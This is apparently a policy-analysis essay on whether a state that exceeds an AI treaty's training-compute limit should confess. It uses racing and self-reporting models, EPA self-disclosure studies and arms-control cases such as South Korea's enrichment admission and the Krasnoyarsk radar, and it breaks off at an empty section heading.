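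Secrecy carried its own risk, because states that know the enforcer sometimes hides violations are no longer reassured by its silence and may arm against a violation that never happened. The world discovered how advanced Iraq's nuclear programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, gained stronger powers in the following years. Carnegie and Carson think fear of other hidden programmes was plausibly part of the reason.

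An admission under an AI treaty differs from their model in that A itself publishes the violation. Whether A will return to compliance still matters, and A can influence this by halting the run before reporting it. B would then have little reason to copy a breach that is already over. A finished model is harder to undo. South Korea could cancel a plant for extracting plutonium, but A's engineers will still know how they trained the model after they delete it, and B cannot be sure that they deleted every copy. B may therefore class A with Israel, as a state that has a new capability and will keep it.

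The number of states matters too. One violator among a hundred parties is little evidence about the other 99. But if only two parties can train very large models, one admission means that half of the states the limit actually constrains have exceeded it. The pessimism would be strongest in the treaty's first years, when no state has a long record of compliance to set against the breach. An admission would add little to it if B already assumed that everyone cheats.

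### Racing with and without knowledge of the rival

Even if B does not openly break the treaty, it may react by taking less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state i has a research capability x, which chance draws from between 0 and an upper limit μ. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the state's performance in the race is

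k = x − s

A better performance makes a state more likely to win, but not certain to:

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where j is the other state and m is the decisiveness of the race. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state a 52.5% chance of winning, so luck decides nearly everything. With m = 20, the same lead gives it 88%.

The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both. At η = 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster and will take almost any risk to stop the rival from winning.

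The model compares three situations: neither state knows any capability, even its own; each state knows only its own; or both capabilities are public. The first is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble. For an admission, the relevant comparison is between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on m. In the plotted example, with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

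The answer changes because disclosure has two opposing effects. If it shows that states are far apart in capability, they compete less, since the weaker one cannot expect to catch up and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing. If it shows that they are close, they cut back on safety, since a small gain in speed could decide the race. When the race depends mostly on luck, a small gain in speed helps little, so the first effect is stronger.

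Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had studied a simpler race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised. Any number of teams can take part, and the one with the highest score for capability minus safety always wins, as if m were infinite. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team:

s = gap / η, up to a maximum of 1

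At that level of safety, the second team would gain nothing by taking more risks to overtake the leader. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A disaster can then happen only if the winner is weak, which means every team must be weak. The table shows the chance of a disaster with two teams, calculated from the safety levels that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

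| Enmity and spread of capability | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| η = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Publishing capabilities makes a disaster more likely between bitter enemies. It makes a disaster less likely when rivals are less hostile and differ so little in skill that risk-taking matters more. Armstrong and colleagues called their result a curse of too much information, which is true of the first column but only sometimes of the other two.

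Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War history. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was level or slightly ahead. It made its own delayed satellite project a priority again and put a satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced to match them. According to Carnegie and Carson, the United States had helped keep that secret.

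Their missile example is less convincing. Also in 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but he never backed this up. The US Air Force privately feared that it was far behind, and the United States started a rapid build-up. The authors suggest that credible information might have prevented the race. But by their own figures, the United States had only 40 of these missiles in 1961, when it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. It had more than 1,000 by 1965, nearly all of them built after it learned that it was ahead.

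### A and B when they are close, and when they are far apart

In the models, a state can give up at most one unit of safety, and doing so gains it one unit of performance. A gap of 1 therefore equals the most a laggard could gain by being reckless. A laggard that is more than 1 behind cannot overtake a fully careful leader, even if it abandons every precaution.

Suppose η is 0.9 and the race is perfectly decisive. If A is ahead by 0.1 and both states know it, A's safety is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the chance of a disaster is 89%. If A is ahead by 0.45, the chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 0.9 or more, A takes every precaution and the chance is zero. The absolute numbers mean little, but the differences between them show how much the risk depends on the gap.

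The effect of A's admission depends on what B believed before. If B thought A was far behind and learns that the two are level, B has a new reason to hurry, as the United States had after Sputnik. If B thought they were level and learns that A is far ahead, B may decide that cutting corners is pointless.

Finke's estimate that the United States leads China by about seven months suggests that the real-world rivals are close. In the model's terms, however, the size of the gap depends on whether the laggard could make up seven months by dropping its safety work. The gap is wide if testing and security take only a few weeks of each development cycle, but narrow if a careful laboratory holds a finished AI system back for half a year.

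A moderate lead may be more dangerous than being level. In a different model, which lets the laggard catch up over time, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a capable and very hostile laggard takes more risks while it is somewhat behind than after it has caught up. A weaker or less hostile laggard waits. On this view, the worst news A could give a hostile B is that A's lead is large enough for B to lose if it is careful but small enough for B to win if it takes risks.

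None of these models includes a treaty, and none quite describes an admission. When A confesses, B learns about A but A learns nothing new about B, so an admission matches neither the private nor the public case. Emery-Xu and colleagues also take what each side knows as given and leave voluntary disclosure to future research. In a summary of their paper, they advise against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

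The treaty itself affects m, so the dependence on decisiveness is still useful. Under a cap on training compute, a state can improve its models mainly by finding better methods, and nobody knows which ideas will work or when. Luck therefore plays a large part in the race, and disclosure should be fairly safe. If the cap breaks down, each state can buy more chips and use scaling laws to forecast part of the gain. More effort then leads more reliably to a better model, so m rises and an admission between close rivals becomes more dangerous. A would therefore do better to confess while B still expects the treaty to last.

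### When showing strength helps

B's new knowledge may also benefit A. States sometimes reveal secret military capabilities on purpose, to deter a rival or discourage it from competing. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that a state is more likely to do this when it could duplicate the capability by other means and when the rival may not be able to counter it. They focus on capabilities that can become useless once the rival understands them, such as a cyberattack through a flaw that a software update would fix.

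Long illustrated the argument with submarines in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, which gave it a warning of war that it could not easily get otherwise. It kept this ability secret because it expected the Soviets to fix the problem quickly if they found out. A spy ring led by John Walker then betrayed the secret, and the Soviet navy switched to longer-range missiles that it could fire from safer waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability and believed that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quieter submarines. This time American admirals discussed the ability openly in Congress. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly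 effective, though its effect is hard to separate from everything else that was weakening the Soviet Union.

If A's over-limit model is very strong, A could hope that B might conclude that breaking the treaty would start a race B was bound to lose. Disclosure would also weaken much of what an AI model can do less than it would weaken a secret cyberattack. A model that writes excellent software can still do so after B finds out about it, but if B learns of a particular software flaw that the model has discovered, B can repair it.

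Whether A could replace the model depends on why the model is strong. If A's laboratory has a better training method, A can surrender this model and use the method to train another within the limit. If the model is strong only because its training run was four times the limit, A cannot legally train another like it, and giving it up would leave A with nothing to deter B.

Green and Long's other condition, that the rival should have trouble responding, is harder to meet. The Soviet Union could not make its submarines quiet in a few months, but B can match a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days if it has the chips. Even if A's method is ten times as efficient, which amounts to a lead of about two years under the limit, B could make up the difference in a single run by using ten times as much compute. A display of strength might therefore deter a state that is short of chips but push one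 that has plenty into a breach of its own. A report from CSBA, an American defence think tank, suggests revealing secret capabilities to make a rival spend money on countermeasures, but under a limit on AI, B might spend that money on data centres.

A would also have to convince B that the model is as good as A claims. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, explain that a rival tends not to believe a bare claim, but a demonstration may teach it how to respond. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends that a state show what it can do but hide the technical data. A could do this by letting B's experts set the model some difficult problems without giving them the code. Green and Long also describe a method that the United States apparently used in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked but fed it false information about how.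 Copying this would be a bad idea for A, because putting false details in a treaty report would be a second violation.

The benefit also depends on timing. Long doubts the value of revealing a capability in a crisis, because the rival can back down, fix its weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He thinks doing so is more useful in a long peacetime competition, if the state can turn the advantage into a lasting political gain. For example, A might admit its breach during negotiations over new treaty terms and offer to accept stricter inspections if B does the same.

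Deterrence and reassurance also conflict over what A should do with the model. A's threat is more credible if A keeps the model and might use it, but its claim that the run was an accident is more believable if it gives the model up. If A gives it up, the people and methods that produced it may still impress B, but they are also what B would most want to copy.

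## When confession pays and when silence does

A's officials know about the run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and B does not. If they report it, B will learn something about A's laboratories. If they keep quiet, B may never find out, but A will face a heavier penalty if the breach is discovered. Companies that pollute and drivers who cause accidents face a similar choice, and economists have worked out when coming forward is better for the offender.

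### The price of each choice

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, imagine an authority that examines people at random and fines those who have caused harm. Anyone who reports the harm before an examination pays a smaller fine and avoids being examined. People who care only about their expected losses will confess if the smaller fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a full fine of $1,000 and a 20% chance of getting caught, they will confess if the smaller fine is $200 or less. Setting it at $200 doesn't weaken deterrence, because a person planning to cause harm expects to lose $200 with or without a confession. It also saves the authority the expense of examining those who confess.

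Under an AI treaty, an admission has a further cost that no authority sets, the disclosure cost D. Adding D to Kaplow and Shavell's rule gives a simple model of A's decision. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the breach becomes known if A says nothing. Let S be the penalty if that happens, and s the reduced penalty for a state that reports itself. Then

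expected cost of silence = p(S + D)

cost of confession = s + D

D appears in both lines because B learns about A's model in either case once the breach is known. A confesses if s + D is less than p(S + D). Under full leniency, s is zero and the condition becomes

p > D / (D + S)

Suppose S is 10, in whatever unit A's government uses to measure its losses. If A's laboratory trained an ordinary model with well-known methods, D might be 2, and A would confess if it thought the chance of detection was above 17%. If confessing would reveal a method that puts A two years ahead, D might be 40, and A would confess only if it thought that chance was above 80%.

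Solving the condition for s gives the largest penalty at which A would still confess, pS − (1 − p)D. The table shows this penalty for S = 10.

| Detection probability | D = 0 | D = 2 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.8 | −35 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1 | −27.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | −15 |
| 80% | 8 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 8.8 | 5 |

The column for D = 0 shows Kaplow and Shavell's original rule. A negative number means that the treaty body would have to forgive the whole penalty and also pay A to confess. At D = 40 and a 50% chance of detection, the payment would have to be worth 15, or one and a half times the full penalty. The treaty body could hardly offer that, because it cannot observe D. A state with a trivial breach could claim to have given up a valuable secret and collect the same payment.

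Leniency therefore cannot make up for a large D unless detection is already likely. Where D is small, leniency can also do harm by making a breach more attractive. At D = 2 and even odds of detection, A expects to lose 6 if it breaches and stays silent, so it would still confess if the penalty for confessing were just under 4. With no penalty, A would lose only 2 by breaching and confessing.

Raising the full penalty would help in principle. With D at 40 and a detection probability of 20%, S would have to exceed 160, four times the value of the secret. Other states would have to be willing to impose such a penalty on a major power, and A would have to believe that they were. Better detection looks more practical, but it works best against the breaches that reveal least. A laboratory that exceeds the limit by using a huge number of chips is fairly easy to find, and B learns mainly that A has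 many chips. A laboratory with a much better method needs fewer chips for a model of the same quality, so p is lower and D is higher.

### Waiting until the secret is stale

Kaplow and Shavell argue that the less evidence the police have when someone confesses, the more the penalty should be reduced. A treaty could apply the same rule by offering A full leniency if it confesses before B asks for an inspection, and very little if it confesses afterwards.

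However, A can gain by waiting, because the disclosure cost D falls as B's laboratories catch up. Suppose D starts at 40 and halves every year. The detection probability at which A would confess then falls from 80% to 67% after one year, 50% after two and 33% after three. If A always put the remaining chance of detection at 60%, it would report the run two years late, when nobody could halt it. A deadline for leniency would make waiting less attractive, but A would still prefer silence to an immediate report while D was 40.

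The model also assumes that B learns as much from catching A as from A's own report. This is doubtful, since an inspector who finds an unreported cluster may never see the AI model's test scores. If detection reveals only half of what an admission would, A's expected loss from silence is p(S + D/2). With D = 40 and S = 10, that is at most 30, which is less than the 40 A would lose by confessing, so A would stay silent even if it were certain to be caught. A confession may also reveal little if B's spies have already found the AI model and kept quiet about it. A confidential channel would change the calculation too, because B might not see the report.

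The calculation also omits several benefits of confessing. Other states might help A secure the model or supervise its industry, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol helped countries that could not meet their targets. A might earn a reputation for honesty that makes its next denial more believable, and B might confess in turn when it commits a breach. If these benefits are worth V, A's loss from confessing is s + D − V. With D = 40, even odds and full leniency, V would have to exceed 15 for confession to be better than silence.

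The model itself may also be dangerous. If it has escaped A's control or someone has stolen a copy, A is at risk along with everyone else and may need other countries to search their networks. If A can end the danger by deleting the files, it has much less reason to confess, because it can delete them in secret.

Some violators stay silent because they have misjudged their position. Kaplow and Shavell point out that people may underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, or may not know that they have broken a rule. A laboratory that counts its operations by the wrong method can break a rule without knowing it, and leniency will not lead a government to admit a breach it has not heard of.

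### When openness makes a treaty impossible

The fear of revealing too much also affects whether states sign a treaty at all. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a transparency–security trade-off to explain why states go on paying for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides with the same balance of power at less expense. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but this could reveal enough to endanger its own security.

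In the model, two states, A and B, repeatedly divide something they both want. A might arm, and B watches for it. In each round, B either makes A an offer or starts a costly conflict, which can be a war or an arms race. A decides whether to let inspectors in and whether to try to arm. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B finds out at once. If it fails, B detects it with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors have access. Under a deal, B makes generous offers as long as it sees no arming.

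Any deal has to meet a transparency requirement, which means that A must expect to lose more by cheating than it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]Z ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Z is the surplus both sides gain by avoiding the cost of arming or fighting. W is what A could obtain once armed, V is what it gets if B catches it and the deal collapses, and δ, which is less than 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward A can expect to lose, either because the attempt succeeds and B then knows, or because it fails and B detects it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

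How quickly a state can arm strongly affects how much its rival needs to detect. Suppose δ = 0.9, k = 0.1, W = 5 and V = 3, and B would tolerate A's arming if there were no deal. If one attempt in ten succeeds, Z is 0.53 and B needs to detect only about 8% of failed attempts. If one in five succeeds, Z falls to 0.36 and B needs to detect about 76%. These inputs are invented, but a state that can finish a forbidden training run in 100 days is closer to the second case than one that needs years to build a battleship.

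The second condition is the security requirement. Inspectors who come to check for forbidden weapons may also learn where to aim a strike or how weak the army is, so B's prospects in a conflict improve as τ rises. Call the value of these prospects W_B(τ). Let X be what A could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, and T the total value of everything the two sides have to divide. The deal is secure enough only if

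W_B(τ) + X ≤ T

If the two add up to more than T, no division can satisfy both states, and one of them will abandon the deal.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring and the second a maximum. If B's own spies and satellites already provide the minimum, the states can agree without inspections. If they do not, and the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is viable, although both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In an appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

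In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open. They failed to limit air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to military production and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped trusting its promise of protection. In the 1980s, American officials proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves. Coe and Vaynman also attribute the failure to reach a deal with Iraq before 2003 to this trade-off between verifying compliance and revealing military capability.

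The British and American records show clearly that officials worried about revealing their capabilities to rivals. It is harder to know whether the great powers would otherwise have reached agreements, since they also disagreed about what the limits should be. The comparison with aircraft is worrying for AI because B would need to look closely inside A's data centres to find out what the chips are being used for, and these buildings also hold A's most valuable software.

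### How an admission differs from an inspection

Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as one way for a state to open itself to monitoring, and they note that others can infer more from such reports than the state intended. They don't develop the point, but A's report is a good example, since the compute and the test scores together would reveal how efficient A's methods are.

An inspection mostly risks exposing secrets near the thing being inspected. Negotiators can have those secrets moved or covered, or limit where inspectors may go. In an admission, the breach itself is often the sensitive information, so State A can leave out details but still reveals that the run succeeded.

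Inspectors also visit every party, so a visit to A's data centre is no sign that A has done anything wrong, whereas an admission singles A out. A has more control over an admission than over an inspector, because it chooses the timing and wording, but B has less reason to believe the result. B will probably ask for an inspection to confirm the account, and A then faces the drawbacks of both. A state that regrets letting inspectors in can also expel them, as Coe and Vaynman's model allows, but it cannot take back an admission.

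Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that succeeds in arming reveals its new power immediately, because it wants better offers. This assumption fits AI badly. But they also cite research showing that states may hide their strength, even at the risk of war, if the opponent could respond with countermeasures. A would have the same reason to hide a new training method, since B might copy it within months.

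### What B can learn from silence

Silence doesn't always protect A, because B may draw conclusions from it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument separately in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their goods. A seller can prove the quality or say nothing, but cannot lie. If buyers assume that silent sellers have average goods, every seller with better goods gains by proving their quality. The sellers who stay silent then have below-average goods, so buyers lower their estimate, and the best of the remaining sellers now gain by speaking. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst goods has no reason to speak.

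A state with a small breach has a reason to admit it if a rival suspects a larger one. If state B suspects that state A exceeded the limit a hundredfold, A gains by proving that the breach was only fourfold. If every state reasoned like this, B could treat a silent state as the worst offender.

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose the truth about each state's training runs has a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most reassuring, and the scores are evenly spread. Proving a score costs c. If all states below some score t stay silent, B will assume that a silent state has the average score, t/2. A state exactly at t gains nothing either way, so

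t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c

When the cost c is 0.1, the lowest fifth of states stay silent, and when it is 0.5, all of them do. Under an AI treaty, c includes the disclosure cost. A state that has obeyed every rule may still refuse to prove it, because the proof would expose a better training method. B therefore can't assume that a silent state has broken the treaty.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye identified another way to hide. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a government has no proof to offer, perhaps because it has not looked into what its companies are doing. These governments have an average score of 0.5, and B cannot tell them apart from the ones that are keeping quiet on purpose. The dividing score is then the average of the whole silent group:

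t = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75t × t/2) / (0.25 + 0.75t)

The solution is t = 1/3, so a third of the governments that know the truth can hide among those that don't. If the chance of having no proof falls to 4%, only a sixth can.

Silence is even less suspicious when breaches are rare. If 5% of states break the limit in a given year and half of those confess, the chance that a silent state has broken it is 2.6%. B would have no good reason to challenge A for staying silent.

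A treaty could make it harder to stay silent about a breach by requiring every state to declare regularly that it has nothing to report. The declaration could accompany the regular updates to the chip register that the 2025 draft already requires. States that had obeyed the limit could sign it without revealing anything about their models. A state that had broken the limit would have to confess, publicly miss the deadline or lie.

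Lying can carry its own penalty. Kaplow and Shavell note that American law punishes failure to report a release of hazardous substances separately from the release itself. If a false declaration adds 10 to A's penalty of 10, the detection probability above which A would confess under full leniency falls from 80% to 67% when D is 40, and from 17% to 9% when D is 2. Officials who have to sign the declaration also have a reason to question their laboratories before signing, so fewer governments can claim they didn't know about a breach.

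But Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on statements that others can check. B learns nothing from a signature if a guilty government would sign as readily as an innocent one. Inspections have to make lying risky, and Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests whom to inspect. When harmful acts vary in seriousness, the authority should most often examine people who report nothing, less often those who admit to minor harm, and never those who admit to the worst harm, because they have nothing worse to conceal. A treaty body would still want to check that a confessed run had stopped, but it would be a mistake to concentrate on the states that confess and accept everyone else's declarations.

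### Which companies confess

No state has yet had to choose between confessing and staying silent under an AI treaty, but thousands of American companies have made a similar choice. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, which offers leniency for violations that companies report themselves. An EPA fine has one part that takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule and another that punishes it for the gravity of the offence. A company that finds a violation through regular checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 can avoid the whole punitive part, but it still has to pay back its savings. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify.

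Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations self-reported in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with violations the EPA had found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations but only 17.0% of the others. The average fine for self-reported violations, before any leniency, was $5,674 per violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. The telephone company GTE alone reported hundreds of failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

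Some of this difference arises because the policy excludes serious harm. A few huge cases also accounted for a large share of the violations, but the pattern remained when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case.

One explanation concerns the part of the fine that the EPA does not forgive, which is the money the company saved by breaking the rules. Let F be the full fine, x the punitive share that the EPA waives, and p the chance of being caught. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), and one that stays silent expects to pay pF, so reporting is cheaper if p is greater than 1 − x. GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the EPA waived $2.38 million, so confessing made sense if GTE thought its chance of being caught was above about 2%. If a factory's savings from polluting equaled the punitive part of its fine, the chance would have to exceed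 50%.

This is the same condition as A's under full leniency, with the company's savings in place of D. Both are losses that remain after the authority has forgiven all it will. Pfaff and Sanchirico knew how the fine was divided in only eight cases, too few to test the idea properly, but in six of them the savings made up about 2% of the fine or less.

They also suggest that some companies may have reported small violations to distract the EPA from large ones. Companies may also stay silent for fear of lawsuits, because a company that admits to illegal emissions gives private plaintiffs evidence against it. That cost resembles D more closely than the repayment does, since it comes from third parties who read the admission and the EPA cannot waive it.

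### Whether surveillance produces confessions

The model predicts more admissions where detection is more likely. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found this among facilities covered by the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer attention. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* also found more disclosures from facilities that inspectors visited often.

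*Corporate self policing and the environment* reached the opposite conclusion. It compared 551 companies that had used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led to more disclosure. But every company in the second group had been caught breaking an environmental law. Such companies have probably been inspected more than most, which would make it hard to see whether inspections led the first group to disclose. That makes Short and Toffel's result more convincing, though regulators did not choose at random whom to inspect in either study.

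Tougher enforcement does not always lead to more confessions. *Coming Forward* followed more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected their published earnings after wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to do this in response to informal pressure from others in their industry and less likely in response to formal sanctions by regulators. This fits the model if sanctions fall on those who confess as well as those who get caught, because s then rises along with S. Raising a treaty's penalties without protecting states that report themselves could therefore lead to fewer admissions.

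Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), a study of air pollution rules, found that regulators paid less attention to facilities after they reported themselves, especially if they had good records. These facilities also had better compliance records later, but inspectors may have become more forgiving towards them, so their compliance could have improved less than their records did. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), describes regulators treating a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moving their efforts elsewhere.

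It would be risky for a treaty body to inspect states less often after they confess. A state could admit to moving a truckload of chips without notice and hope for fewer visits to the data centre where it was training a forbidden model. The companies' better records suggest that most of them were not confessing to small breaches to hide larger ones, but a state would have far more to gain from doing so.

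### How far companies can stand in for states

Almost all the evidence from the Audit Policy concerns confessions with a small D. It supports the prediction that violators confess when disclosure does them little harm, and the shortage of serious cases fits the prediction that they otherwise keep quiet. If states behave the same way, a treaty body will hear mostly about late register updates and miscounted chips. It could receive dozens of these admissions a year without learning of a single large training run, so the number of admissions would be a poor measure of how well the treaty was working.

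States have stronger reasons for silence than these companies did. The EPA can fine a company or take it to court, but doesn't compete with it for customers. Under an AI treaty, B would help decide A's penalty and would also benefit from learning A's secrets. Companies can judge the chance of detection from thousands of past inspections, but in a treaty's first years a state would have almost no such record. A government that is too confident of its secrecy will underestimate p and stay silent when it should confess.

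The evidence applies more directly within A. The laboratory that trained the model is a company, and A's government can inspect it, fine it and offer it leniency, much as the EPA does with the companies it regulates. The laboratory also loses less by telling its own government than A loses by telling B. Domestic leniency could therefore lead the laboratory to report the breach early enough for the government to halt the training run. A would still face the harder decision of whether to tell anyone else.

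## What past arms control confessions revealed and cost

A handful of governments have had to decide whether to admit a breach of other arms control treaties. South Korea admitted to secret nuclear experiments, the Soviet Union to an illegal radar, and Russia to a biological weapons programme. Iran told inspectors about a hidden enrichment plant, though it denied breaking any rule. What each government revealed depended on how much its rivals already knew.

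### Milligrams of uranium in South Korea

On 23 August 2004, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at a state research institute had secretly enriched uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists used lasers to make 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to 10.2% on average and 77% at most. This uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

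The enrichment percentages revealed more than the quantity of uranium. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* says most analysts had assumed that South Korea kept strictly to the nuclear rules. Now they knew that its lasers could enrich uranium. The IAEA checked the percentages partly by modelling the declared equipment on a computer, and a rival with the same description of the equipment could have done the same. The agency marked its report "for official use only" on 11 November and released it to the public 15 days later.

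South Korea had good reason to expect discovery. It had refused the IAEA's requests to visit its laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. Its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, took effect in February 2004. South Korea let inspectors into the centre in March but would not let them take samples until it had filed its first declaration under the protocol. It still maintained that the laser work involved no nuclear material. It confessed when it filed that declaration, just before inspectors could test the centre for traces of uranium.

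South Korea had even less choice about disclosing an older experiment with plutonium, the other main bomb material. Inspectors had found two suspicious particles at a reactor site in Seoul in 1997. When they asked about plutonium work in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any. After more samples confirmed the finding, it conceded in March 2004 that scientists at the site had tried in 1982 to separate plutonium from a small fuel assembly containing about 0.7 grams of it.

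The August declaration was also incomplete. Inspectors uncovered some of the work on uranium metal, and South Korea described a third experiment, in chemical enrichment, only after the IAEA asked about it. The government said that it had learned of the laser enrichment in June 2004 and that only the institute's president had authorised it. The IAEA said it would investigate further. A might give the same weak-control explanation for its laboratory.

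The IAEA's governing board called South Korea's failure to report a "serious concern", but noted the small quantities involved, welcomed the country's cooperation and imposed no penalty (IAEA, 2004). The Japan Times (2004) described the government as embarrassed to be on a list with Iran and North Korea. *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (Global Issues, 2009) objected that the IAEA kept investigating Iran for similar breaches, although only South Korea had enriched uranium to a level that pointed to weapons. Iran's programme was much larger, so the difference in treatment doesn't prove favouritism. But South Korea was an American ally with few enemies on the board, and a less popular state could not count on the same reception.

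North Korea exploited South Korea's admission. Its envoy to the United Nations accused the United States of "double standards", RFE/RL (2004) reported, and North Korea warned of a nuclear arms race. An official newspaper then said that, because of the South's experiments, the country would not give up nuclear development, according to Fox News. North Korea also cited the experiments when it stayed away from talks on its own weapons.

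North Korea's complaint about the South's confession looks like a pretext. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Skips Six-Party Talks* notes that North Korea had already signalled a delay in August, when it blamed remarks by President Bush. In late September it announced that it had made weapons material from about 8,000 spent fuel rods, a project far too advanced to be a response to the confession. Cossa (2004), in *Seoul Should Call Pyongyang’s Bluff*, treated the complaint as a bluff. The South's admission still did harm by giving the North a public excuse at an awkward moment, even if the North did not learn how to build anything from it.

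### A radar that everyone could see

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, because a radar looking across the interior could help guide interceptors. In July 1983 an American satellite detected an enormous radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. It could act as the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

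The Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In private, Vitaly Katayev, an official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in December 1986 that it contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. George Washington University has posted his note in translation. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes an internal CIA report from June 1986 that had already correctly identified the radar as an early-warning station, meant to close a gap in Soviet coverage. The Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and to be near transport.

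In September 1987, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov took members of the US Congress to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to halt construction for a year, but the American secretary of state insisted on demolishing the radar. Five senior Soviet officials then advised holding out for American concessions in return for action on the radar. Moscow was still attaching conditions in August 1988, according to an American statement in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (1988).

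Gorbachev dropped the conditions in September 1989. On 23 October his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, openly violated the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* quotes him as saying the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman doubts this, because two years earlier Shevardnadze had signed the advice to hold out for concessions.

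The confession gave the United States almost no new information. The Soviet Union lost the radar, but Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, argues that this did not matter much, because only American submarine missiles in the Pacific could have exploited the remaining gap, and they were unsuited to a disarming first strike. In return, the admission took away an argument for American missile defences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*. Soviet workers had started to dismantle the station by May 1990 to clear the way for a treaty on strategic arms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

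### Half a confession about biological weapons

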